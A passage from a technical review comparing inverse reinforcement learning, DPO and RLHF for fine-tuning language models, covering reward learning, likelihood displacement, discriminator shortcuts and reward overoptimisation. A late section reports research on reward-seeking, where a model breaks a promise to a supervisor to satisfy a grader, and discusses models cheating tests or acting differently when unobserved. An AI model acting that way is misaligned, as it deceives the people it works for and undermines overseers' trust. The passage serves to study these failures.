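Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, meaning that for many problems a good solution is easier to recognise than to produce. In their example of a maze, learning what counts as a good path only requires seeing some paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall, marked as better than anything else, while learning the route directly requires examples that show which way to turn at every point.

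Text has a similar structure. A reward model scores a finished output, but a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference model, the ideal raw score for a token is

$$Q(x,y_{\le t})=\log\sum_{\text{completions of }y_{\le t}}e^{r(x,y)}.$$

Suppose two completions of token A have rewards of 2 and 0, and both completions of token B have a reward of 1. The scores are 2.13 for A and 1.69 for B, so the policy should choose A about 61% of the time. At the 53-token limit in these experiments, the sum includes a vast number of completions. DPO has to learn these sums from the preference pairs because its implicit reward consists of token probabilities.

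Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are large enough for both. The reward model therefore probably learns a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for it. DPO searches among all policies, including those that are optimal only for complicated rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that if reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum, RLHF gives the maximum-likelihood policy among those that are optimal for simple rewards. This would explain how training on the model's own samples can help even though it creates no information. Using a reward model in effect adds the assumption that the raters' preferences follow a simple rule, which makes up for missing data if it is right.

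Some of the evidence fits this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online training would lose its advantage on tasks where checking is no easier than generating. With two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, while with full-length summaries the rise was almost ten points. When the reward was ROUGE-L overlap with a hidden reference summary, online DPO scored 0.352 and ordinary DPO scored 0.354.

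Both tests have other possible explanations. A two-word summary also leaves little room for early mistakes to spoil later words. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict overlap with a text it could not see, so its rankings were probably poor, and training on poor rankings should fail under any theory. The paper's explanation implies that the gap disappears with unlimited data, but online DPO kept a lead of 10 to 12 points at every dataset size tested. The researchers suggest that even the full dataset was too small to close the gap.

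The experiment on narrow data fits this explanation less well. When the SFT model had written all the training pairs, online DPO starting from that model only roughly matched ordinary DPO. Judging summaries should still have been easier than writing them, so the explanation predicts that online DPO would do better here too. In the main experiment, the human-labelled summaries came from many different models, so some of online DPO's lead there may have come from training on output like its own.

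### Does the implicit reward fail for another reason?

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that DPO's implicit reward is inaccurate because the policy has to learn to generate. They prove that the implicit reward can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta/\beta=2.3$, that factor is about ten, so correct answers with a total probability of $10^{-20}$ under the reference model reach at most about $10^{-19}$. The policy would almost never produce one, even though its implicit reward ranks them all above the wrong answers.

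They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find in general but easy to check. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the policy itself generated no valid routes.

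Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. If answers are one word long and the network's internal representations are held fixed, training on a preference for "yes" over "no" changes the raw scores of only those two words, so the gap between the implicit rewards of "sure" and "never" stays the same. An ordinary reward model scores the internal representation. "Yes" and "sure" probably have similar representations, so what the model learns about one carries over to the other. In an experiment with answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement, both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward model's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit reward's accuracy fell to about 2%, far below chance.

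This revises the explanation for online DPO's success more than it refutes that explanation. The reward model may help because its scores still hold when an answer is worded differently, whether or not judging an answer is simpler than writing one. In tests with models of up to 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models did better than implicit ones on paraphrased and translated answers. But when Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on general chat and tested them on mathematics and code, the implicit reward models did about as well or better.

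### From preference pairs to demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues expect similar arguments to apply to demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng made much the same case for IRL, using motorway driving as an example.

However, demonstrations raise a problem that preference pairs mostly avoid. Raters label pairs by quality, and both outputs often come from similar models. In IRL, as Sun and van der Schaar warned, the simplest reward may be one that detects whether the demonstrator or the model wrote the output, and a bias towards simple rewards then leads to the wrong reward. The explanation should hold best where quality is easy to check and style reveals little about the source, as in the number puzzles on which RARO beat SFT.

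### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A rival explanation is that SFT trains the model to predict each token from text the expert wrote (teacher forcing), but when the model generates, it continues from its own text. If each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake, a 200-token answer has only a 13% chance of containing none. After a mistake, the text may look unlike anything in the demonstrations, which makes further mistakes more likely, a problem called compounding error.

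Training on the model's own samples can reduce its errors without any new information about the expert, because it trains the policy on the situations the policy reaches. This would be unnecessary if the policy matched the expert perfectly on every prefix, but real policies never do.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that the standard version of this argument applies to language models. A car that drifts out of its lane can steer back, but a language model can only add tokens, so a wrong word stays in the text. This objection is weaker for models that reason before they answer, since they can abandon a wrong approach during the reasoning trace.

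Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether IRL helps when training takes the rest of the sequence into account. They adapted inverse soft Q-learning, an IRL method that learns the value of each action instead of a separate reward. For a language model, the value of a token can be its raw score before normalisation. Let $q_t$ be the raw score of the expert's token at position $t$, and $v_t$ the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the raw scores there. The token's log probability is then $q_t-v_t$, and training minimises the average over demonstrations of

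$$\underbrace{-(q_t-v_t)}_{\text{SFT}}\;+\;\lambda\,\underbrace{(q_t-\gamma v_{t+1})^2}_{\text{temporal difference}},$$

where $\gamma$ discounts the future. The difference $q_t-\gamma v_{t+1}$ is the implied reward for the token, so the second term keeps implied rewards small. It also ties a token's score to the value of the position it leads to. SFT leaves that link free, since adding 5 to every raw score at one position changes no probability. If the expert's token scores 2 and the two possible next tokens score 1 each, then $v_{t+1}=1.69$ and the squared difference is 0.09 with $\gamma=1$. If the next scores are 5 and 0, it is about 9. With $\lambda=0$ the method is SFT.

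The basic version of the method needs no samples from the policy. Wulfmeier and colleagues used it to fine-tune T5 and PaLM 2 models, small by current standards, on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. Compared with SFT, it gave small gains in task performance and larger gains in diversity, measured by how little a model's outputs overlap with one another. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT also increased diversity but sharply reduced performance.

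Adding the model's own samples made the outputs much more varied but barely improved performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the small gain to the model's inability to undo mistakes. Sampling helped the learned reward more. With one-tenth of the data drawn from the policy, the rank correlation between the implied reward and a summary's word overlap with the reference was 0.64, against −0.05 for SFT. In mathematics, the implied reward's correlation with answer correctness was only 0.17.

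Gains in task performance were larger for longer outputs and smaller datasets. Compounding error would explain the effect of length. The effect of dataset size is simpler to explain, because SFT overfitted badly on the smallest datasets and the extra term prevented this.

### Matching the features of sampled text

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, train on samples to correct this drift. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), compares the average features of sampled text with those of reference text and minimises

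$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}[f(x,y)]\,\Big\|^2\right].$$

Abbeel and Ng also matched average features, but here $f$ consists of the internal activations of a frozen copy of the starting model, taken a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the network. For $n$ samples and a reference $y_E$, each sample gets the reward

$$r(y_j)=2f(y_j)\cdot f(y_E)-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}f(y_j)\cdot f(y_k).$$

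The first term rewards resemblance to the reference, and the second penalises resemblance to the other samples. Suppose that experts answer a prompt in two equally common ways, with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and that three of the model's four samples give the first answer. Averaged over references, those three samples each receive a reward of −0.33 and the fourth receives 1, so training makes the second answer more likely. If the samples split evenly, all four receive 0.33 and training favours neither answer.

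The model writes samples of only eight tokens, starting from many points in each reference text, and a policy gradient uses them to update the model. Jelassi and colleagues usually add a small amount of the SFT loss. The table shows their best results for Qwen2.5-1.5B after training on 100,000 programming questions. The last column is the SFT loss on held-out reference answers, where lower is better.

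| Method | Accuracy, most likely answer | At least one of 16 samples correct | Held-out SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4 | 71.5 | 0.338 |
| SFT | 48.3 | 72.8 | 0.289 |
| RLVR | 53.5 | 75.2 | 0.774 |
| EBFT | 54.8 | 77.1 | 0.207 |

EBFT matches RLVR without running any tests on the code. On raw GitHub code, which has no tests, it raised accuracy to 54.8%, compared with 50.4% for SFT. It also slightly beat SFT on translation. The improvement on programming questions held for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters too.

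Surprisingly, EBFT lowers the SFT loss more than SFT does, even when its objective has no SFT term. Jelassi and colleagues point out that their objective, with the features suitably rescaled, is close to a KL divergence when the policy is near the data. That explains why the two goals agree, but not why EBFT should do better. SFT's held-out loss was still falling in its second pass, from 0.301 to 0.289, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. On GitHub code, the two methods had almost the same loss.

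EBFT learns no reward model, so its success can't depend on a reward being easy to learn. Even features from a network with random weights worked only modestly worse. This favours the explanation based on the model's own mistakes. Mistakes have little time to accumulate over eight tokens, but EBFT's advantage in feature matching grew on longer outputs. Another possible reason is that a good continuation worded differently from the reference can still score well on feature matching, while the SFT loss rewards only the exact tokens.

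### When fresh pairs do not help DPO

Fresh samples can also make a model worse. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO, using either fixed pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset or pairs that the model had just generated. The same preference model labelled both kinds. Fresh samples therefore brought new information here, unlike in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

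| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Fresh | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed, then fresh | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, fresh pairs improved Llama three times as much as fixed pairs did. They improved Zephyr less than half as much as fixed pairs, but after a round on fixed pairs, switching to fresh ones helped much more than continuing with fixed ones. Phi-2 got worse at first when trained on fresh pairs.

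Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied examples early in training and high-quality examples later. To separate these properties from freshness, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama, which were better but less varied than the fixed pairs. At the start, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, while the fixed pairs raised it by 12.7. After a round of training on fixed pairs, the Llama pairs raised it by 8.6 points, while more fixed pairs raised it by 3.0.

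They also propose a test for when to switch. A preference model compares the policy's outputs with those in the fixed dataset, and the developer uses whichever kind wins more often. The test picked the more effective data in eight of nine cases across the three models, failing only for Zephyr after a round of training on fresh pairs.

Phi-2's difficulty may matter less for IRL. When both outputs in a pair come from a weak policy, DPO can only teach it to prefer one poor answer to another. IRL always uses a demonstration as the preferred output, however weak the policy is. This becomes a problem once the policy's outputs are as good as the demonstrations, because there is then no reason to prefer the demonstration. A comparison like Sun and colleagues' could show when that happens.

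## How does each approach fail, and what does it cost?

IRL, DPO and RLHF all optimise a stand-in for what people want. In IRL the stand-in is resemblance to the expert, and relying on it causes most of IRL's typical failures.

### Discriminators that learn the wrong difference

A discriminator can use any difference between demonstrations and generated samples, including differences that nobody cares about. Suppose that 90% of the expert's answers and 10% of the policy's use bullet points, that 60% of the expert's and 50% of the policy's are correct, and that the two properties are independent. For an ideal discriminator, adding bullet points raises the log-odds of an answer by

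$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}-\log\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx 4.39,$$

while turning a wrong answer into a correct one raises them by only about 0.41. A policy trained on this reward gains nearly eleven times as much from the bullet points.

Refitting the discriminator fixes this problem, because bullet points no longer raise the reward once the policy uses them as often as the expert does. Refitting does not help where the policy cannot match the expert, for example when a habit of phrasing runs through everything the policy writes. If every answer in a GRPO group shares the habit, the log-odds of all of them fall by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes the effect. The harm is indirect, because once the discriminator can recognise the source by the habit, learning about quality would barely improve its accuracy.

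R-AIRL trains its discriminator with correct policy samples among the positive examples and altered expert solutions among the negative ones. Fanconi and colleagues tested both changes on school maths with a 3-billion-parameter model. When the discriminator simply separated expert solutions from policy samples, the reward's correlation with correctness was 0.18. It rose to 0.47 when they sorted the policy samples by whether the answer was correct, and to 0.54 when they added the altered solutions, which also cut the reward's correlation with formatting to 0.11. With the altered solutions, the gain from using the reward to pick the best of 16 finished answers rose from 8 points to 18.

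### PARED's length shortcut

PARED's reward depends on eight named features, so its developers could see a shortcut in the coefficients before watching a policy exploit it. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once, froze it, and found that longer answers scored as more expert-like. With length measured in units of 2,048 tokens, the coefficients on length and its square were 2.57 and 2.75 for adults, and 3.75 and 0.88 for children. For the adult audience, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the log-odds through these two terms, enough to turn even odds into more than ten to one. Length also interacts with the other features, so this is not its full effect.

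They then trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model against the frozen discriminator, starting from the SFT model, and repeated the run with a discriminator refitted throughout training. With the frozen discriminator, the average answer grew from 574 tokens over the first 50 steps to 1,480 over the last 50. With the refitted one, it grew from 553 to 648. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, so the frozen discriminator kept rewarding length in answers that were already longer than the demonstrations.

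The table also includes two runs that started from the original chat model. The distance is roughly how much the policy's answer lengths would have to change, on average, to match those of the demonstrations. The next column shows how often the discriminator scored a demonstration above a policy answer. All figures except the win rates are averages over the two audiences.

| Starting model | Discriminator | Distance in length | Demonstration scored higher | Win rate against original model |
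|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Frozen | 968 tokens | 8% | 58.1% |
| SFT | Refitted | 154 tokens | 54% | 85.8% |
| Original | Frozen | 73 tokens | 61% | 67.0% |
| Original | Refitted | 71 tokens | 68% | 72.1% |

In the first row, the frozen discriminator rated the policy's long answers as more expert-like than the expert's own 92% of the time. But the policy's win rate under the judge ended far below the 79.0% of the SFT model it started from. The policy trained with refitting beat this policy in 84.2% of direct comparisons.

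Refitting suppressed the shortcut, although answers still grew by 17%. The evidence is one pair of runs, because the policies that started from the original model never developed the problem. For those policies, the direct comparison was close to even (53.4%). Wiliński and colleagues claim only that refitting corrected the failure they observed.

Removing length from the features takes less compute than refitting the discriminator and may work as well. Without length, the frozen discriminator reached 83.7% starting from the SFT model and 83.2% starting from the original model, and refitting raised both to only 84.6%. Most of the benefit of refitting therefore came from controlling for length, which the developer could have left out. For the original model with refitting, leaving length out seems to have raised the result from 72.1% to 84.6%, though these figures come from separate rounds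 of judging. A developer can only remove a shortcut after spotting it, which is much harder when the discriminator is a neural network that reads the whole text.

### Good samples as negatives

IRL treats the policy's samples as worse than the expert's even when they are just as good. With unlimited data, this does limited harm. Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good. The expert gives each half the time, while the policy gives the first 80% of the time. The ideal log-odds that an answer came from the expert rather than the policy are $\log(0.5/0.8)=-0.47$ for the first answer and $\log(0.5/0.2)=0.92$ for the second. Training makes the first answer less likely only until the policy also gives each answer half the time.

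Real datasets usually have one demonstration per prompt. A flexible discriminator can memorise it and then classify every other good answer to that prompt as bad. Fanconi and colleagues prevent this by sorting solutions by their final answer, where those answers can be compared. This introduces some new mistakes because, as they acknowledge, a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and still count as positive. RARO's tie verdict is another remedy that also works for text with no single right answer, provided that the discriminator can recognise when two answers are equally good.

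### Flawed demonstrations

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the quantity and quality of human demonstrations limit supervised learning, whereas reinforcement learning can go beyond them. IRL only partly avoids this limit, because its reward comes from the same demonstrations.

IRL can improve on a flawed expert when the flaw is rare, but optimising the learned reward harder makes a common flaw more frequent. Suppose that 5% of demonstrations contain a certain mistake, and that the reference model produces answers with and without it equally often. Maximum-likelihood IRL with $\beta=1$ then gives clean answers a reward advantage of $\log 19$, or 2.94. If the developer optimises that reward with $\beta=0.5$, the odds in favour of a clean answer rise from 19 to 361, and the policy makes the mistake in under 0.3% of its answers. If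 95% of the demonstrations contain the mistake, the same step raises its frequency to 99.7%.

Li and colleagues say that RFT and IRFT are robust to low-quality demonstrations, but their experiments hardly test this because they used high-quality demonstrations for both methods. The best protection is still to filter the data or add a signal from outside the demonstrations, such as a verifier or preference labels.

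### Keeping adversarial training stable

Whenever the policy changes, the discriminator has to adapt, and the reward is unreliable until it does. This can lead to collapse, as it did with R-AIRL's dense version on one model. To reduce the risk, Fanconi and colleagues train the discriminator for 250 steps before the policy starts to learn, then update it three times for every policy update. They also train it on the 50 most recent batches and clip extreme rewards. The clipping appears to matter least. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on school maths was between 52% and 58% for every limit they tried, and 58% with no limit.

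Training progress is also hard to judge from the training curves. When the discriminator's accuracy falls towards 50%, the policy may have matched the expert, or it may be exploiting a weakness in the discriminator. The learned reward rises in both cases. Fanconi and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring accuracy on held-out problems, but that requires a way to score answers, which users of IRL tend to lack.

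### When DPO lowers the probability of the chosen output

DPO has no discriminator to fool, but its loss depends only on the gap between two outputs. Training can widen the gap while both become less likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, use a reference model that gives the chosen output a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss can then change as follows:

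| | Chosen output | Rejected output | All other outputs | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.69 |
| After training | 20% | 0.1% | 79.9% | 0.52 |

The chosen output has fallen from 40% to 20%, but the rejected one has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, so the ratio between them has improved fiftyfold. Doubling the chosen output to 80% and leaving the rejected one at 10% would reduce the loss only to 0.66. A probability of 40% can grow at most 2.5-fold, while the rejected output's probability can shrink by any factor, so pushing it down is usually the easier way to reduce the loss. The lost probability goes to outputs outside the preference pair.

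Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced it by training models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt with one-word answers. In every case, the probability of the preferred word dropped at some stage, by between 21 and 96 percentage points. Sometimes the drop was harmless because the probability shifted to a variant of the same word, such as from "Yes" to "yes". But when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" gained much of the difference.

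They trace this to the similarity of the two answers. A language model scores a word by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that word, and DPO moves the state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors have two coordinates, agreement and emphasis, with "No" at $(-1,1)$, "Never" at $(-1,2)$ and "Yes" at $(1,0)$. The agreement coordinates of "No" and "Never" cancel, leaving a difference of $(0,-1)$. A step in this direction lowers the score of "No" by 1 and of "Never" by 2, and doesn't change the score of "Yes". Each step therefore strengthens the preference for "No" over "Never", but five steps take a model that starts at 85% "No", 10% "Never" and 5% "Yes" to about 10% "No" and 90% "Yes".

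When Razin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The problem also extends beyond the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025), which proposes another modification of the loss, reports that the likelihood of both chosen and rejected outputs in a test set dropped sharply after DPO.

Adding the SFT loss on the chosen output can help, but Cho and colleagues find that its weight is hard to set. In their 40% and 10% example, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 left the problem in place, 1 worked, and 10 pulled the model far from the reference. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected output's probability in the loss with a mixture of the current and reference probabilities. An equal mixture never falls below half the rejected output's original probability, so pushing that output's probability towards zero does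 little to reduce the loss. The change in the table above would then raise the loss very slightly instead of lowering it. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen output keeps at least half its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step.

Razin and colleagues prefer to filter the data. They score each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of its two outputs are, and discard the most similar pairs. In the refusal experiment, this worked better than adding an SFT term.

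SPIN uses the DPO loss, so it has the same weakness. The problem may get worse with each round, because SPIN's generated samples become more like the demonstrations. This is an inference from the theory, but it would fit the SPIN runs that got worse in later rounds.

### Optimising too far against a reward model

The further training pushes a policy towards higher scores, the more the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label the comparisons instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

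The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original policy. The gold score followed

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\;\text{ for best-of-}N,\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\;\text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-$N$ score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then confirmed that it predicted the results with up to 60,000.

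Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline in gold score. The KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at a given distance from that point the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it does not train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse. However, not every flawed proxy causes a rise and fall in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount still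 ranks them correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. A proxy's errors cause harm when they favour the outputs that optimisation finds.

The 2022 study did not find a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

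The theory treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. Comparisons can identify, at most, the best of the answers they include, and the best of $M$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log M}$ standard deviations above the average. Moving the policy by $K$ can raise the average by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, so the lower of the two limits applies. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

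Because of the logarithm, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the ceiling by only 41%. The rule also implies that the KL budget should grow with $\log M$, since a policy that moves further than its data supports risks exploiting the proxy. Both scaling studies used a gold reward model in place of people, so they leave out any errors that this model shares with its proxies.

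Sun and van der Schaar recommend training several reward models and lowering the policy's reward for outputs on which they disagree, treating disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. IRL can refit its reward without new labels, as PARED does, whereas RLHF has to pay for new comparisons.

### Could a model learn to please the discriminator?

In the failures above, a policy drifts towards whatever scores well. A capable model might also form beliefs about how its outputs are graded and act on them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences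 are reversed. They then gave the models a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint sided with the grader far more consistently. In 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also became more likely to follow the grader over users or leadership as training progressed, though the increase varied between tests. When the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little during training.

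Højmark and colleagues count a reward model as a grader, and a discriminator also fits that description. But their experiments concern beliefs about an automated grader of code, so any conclusion about IRL is an inference. The pressure ought to be similar, because a policy that can work out what the discriminator currently checks will get more reward than one that simply tries to answer well. Refitting the discriminator removes the reward for any particular trick, but it may strengthen the general habit of modelling the grader, since that habit is still rewarded after each refit. RARO could be especially exposed, because the same network is both policy and discriminator.

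A discriminator that reads the whole output penalises anything the expert would not have done, including most ways of cheating a test. VARL's policy cheated far less than one trained on the verifier alone. But a discriminator can only penalise behaviour that it sees, and a model that follows its grader's preferences may behave differently when the context suggests that nobody is grading.

### Computing costs

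Li and colleagues estimate how much compute their two IRL methods use, assuming the reward model and policy are the same size. Generation here means writing one output for every training prompt.

| Method | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | One model in training | One SFT run |
| IRFT and SPIN | One model in training | One SFT run, plus generation |
| RFT, and roughly RLHF | One model in training and one in use | Two SFT runs, plus generation |

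Training a model requires memory for its gradients and activations as well as its weights. The memory estimate for IRFT leaves out the reference model, which is reasonable if the developer computes the reference model's probabilities once and stores them.

The table understates the compute that IRL often needs, because methods based on GRPO generate several outputs per prompt at every step. PARED's training used 80,000 answers of roughly 600 tokens each, or about 48 million tokens, and a scoring model nine times the size of the policy had to process every answer twice.

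Memory is less of an obstacle. Fanconi and colleagues ran each R-AIRL experiment, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, on a single A100-class GPU by storing the weights in 4 bits and training only small added matrices.

### Demonstrations against preference pairs

Comparisons are usually the cheaper kind of data to collect from people, and rankings produce several at once. Each InstructGPT ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. But a reward model needs a fair number of comparisons to be useful. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models barely beat guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not.

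If writing an answer takes ten times as long as comparing two, labellers could make 40,000 comparisons in the time it takes to write 4,000 demonstrations. By Aouad and colleagues' rule, going from 4,000 comparisons to 40,000 would raise the ceiling on the gain by only about 13%. There is no equivalent rule for demonstrations, but in the PARED experiments, going from 500 demonstrations to 4,000 raised the win rate of plain SFT from 57.9% to 79.0%. These are different measures on different tasks, so they do not settle which data is the better use of a labeller's time, but they suggest that it is not always the data that is quicker to produce.

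When a stronger model writes the demonstrations, as in most of the chat experiments, each one requires one generated answer, whereas a new preference pair requires two answers and a judgement between them. Existing records need no new writing, but someone still has to remove the bad ones.
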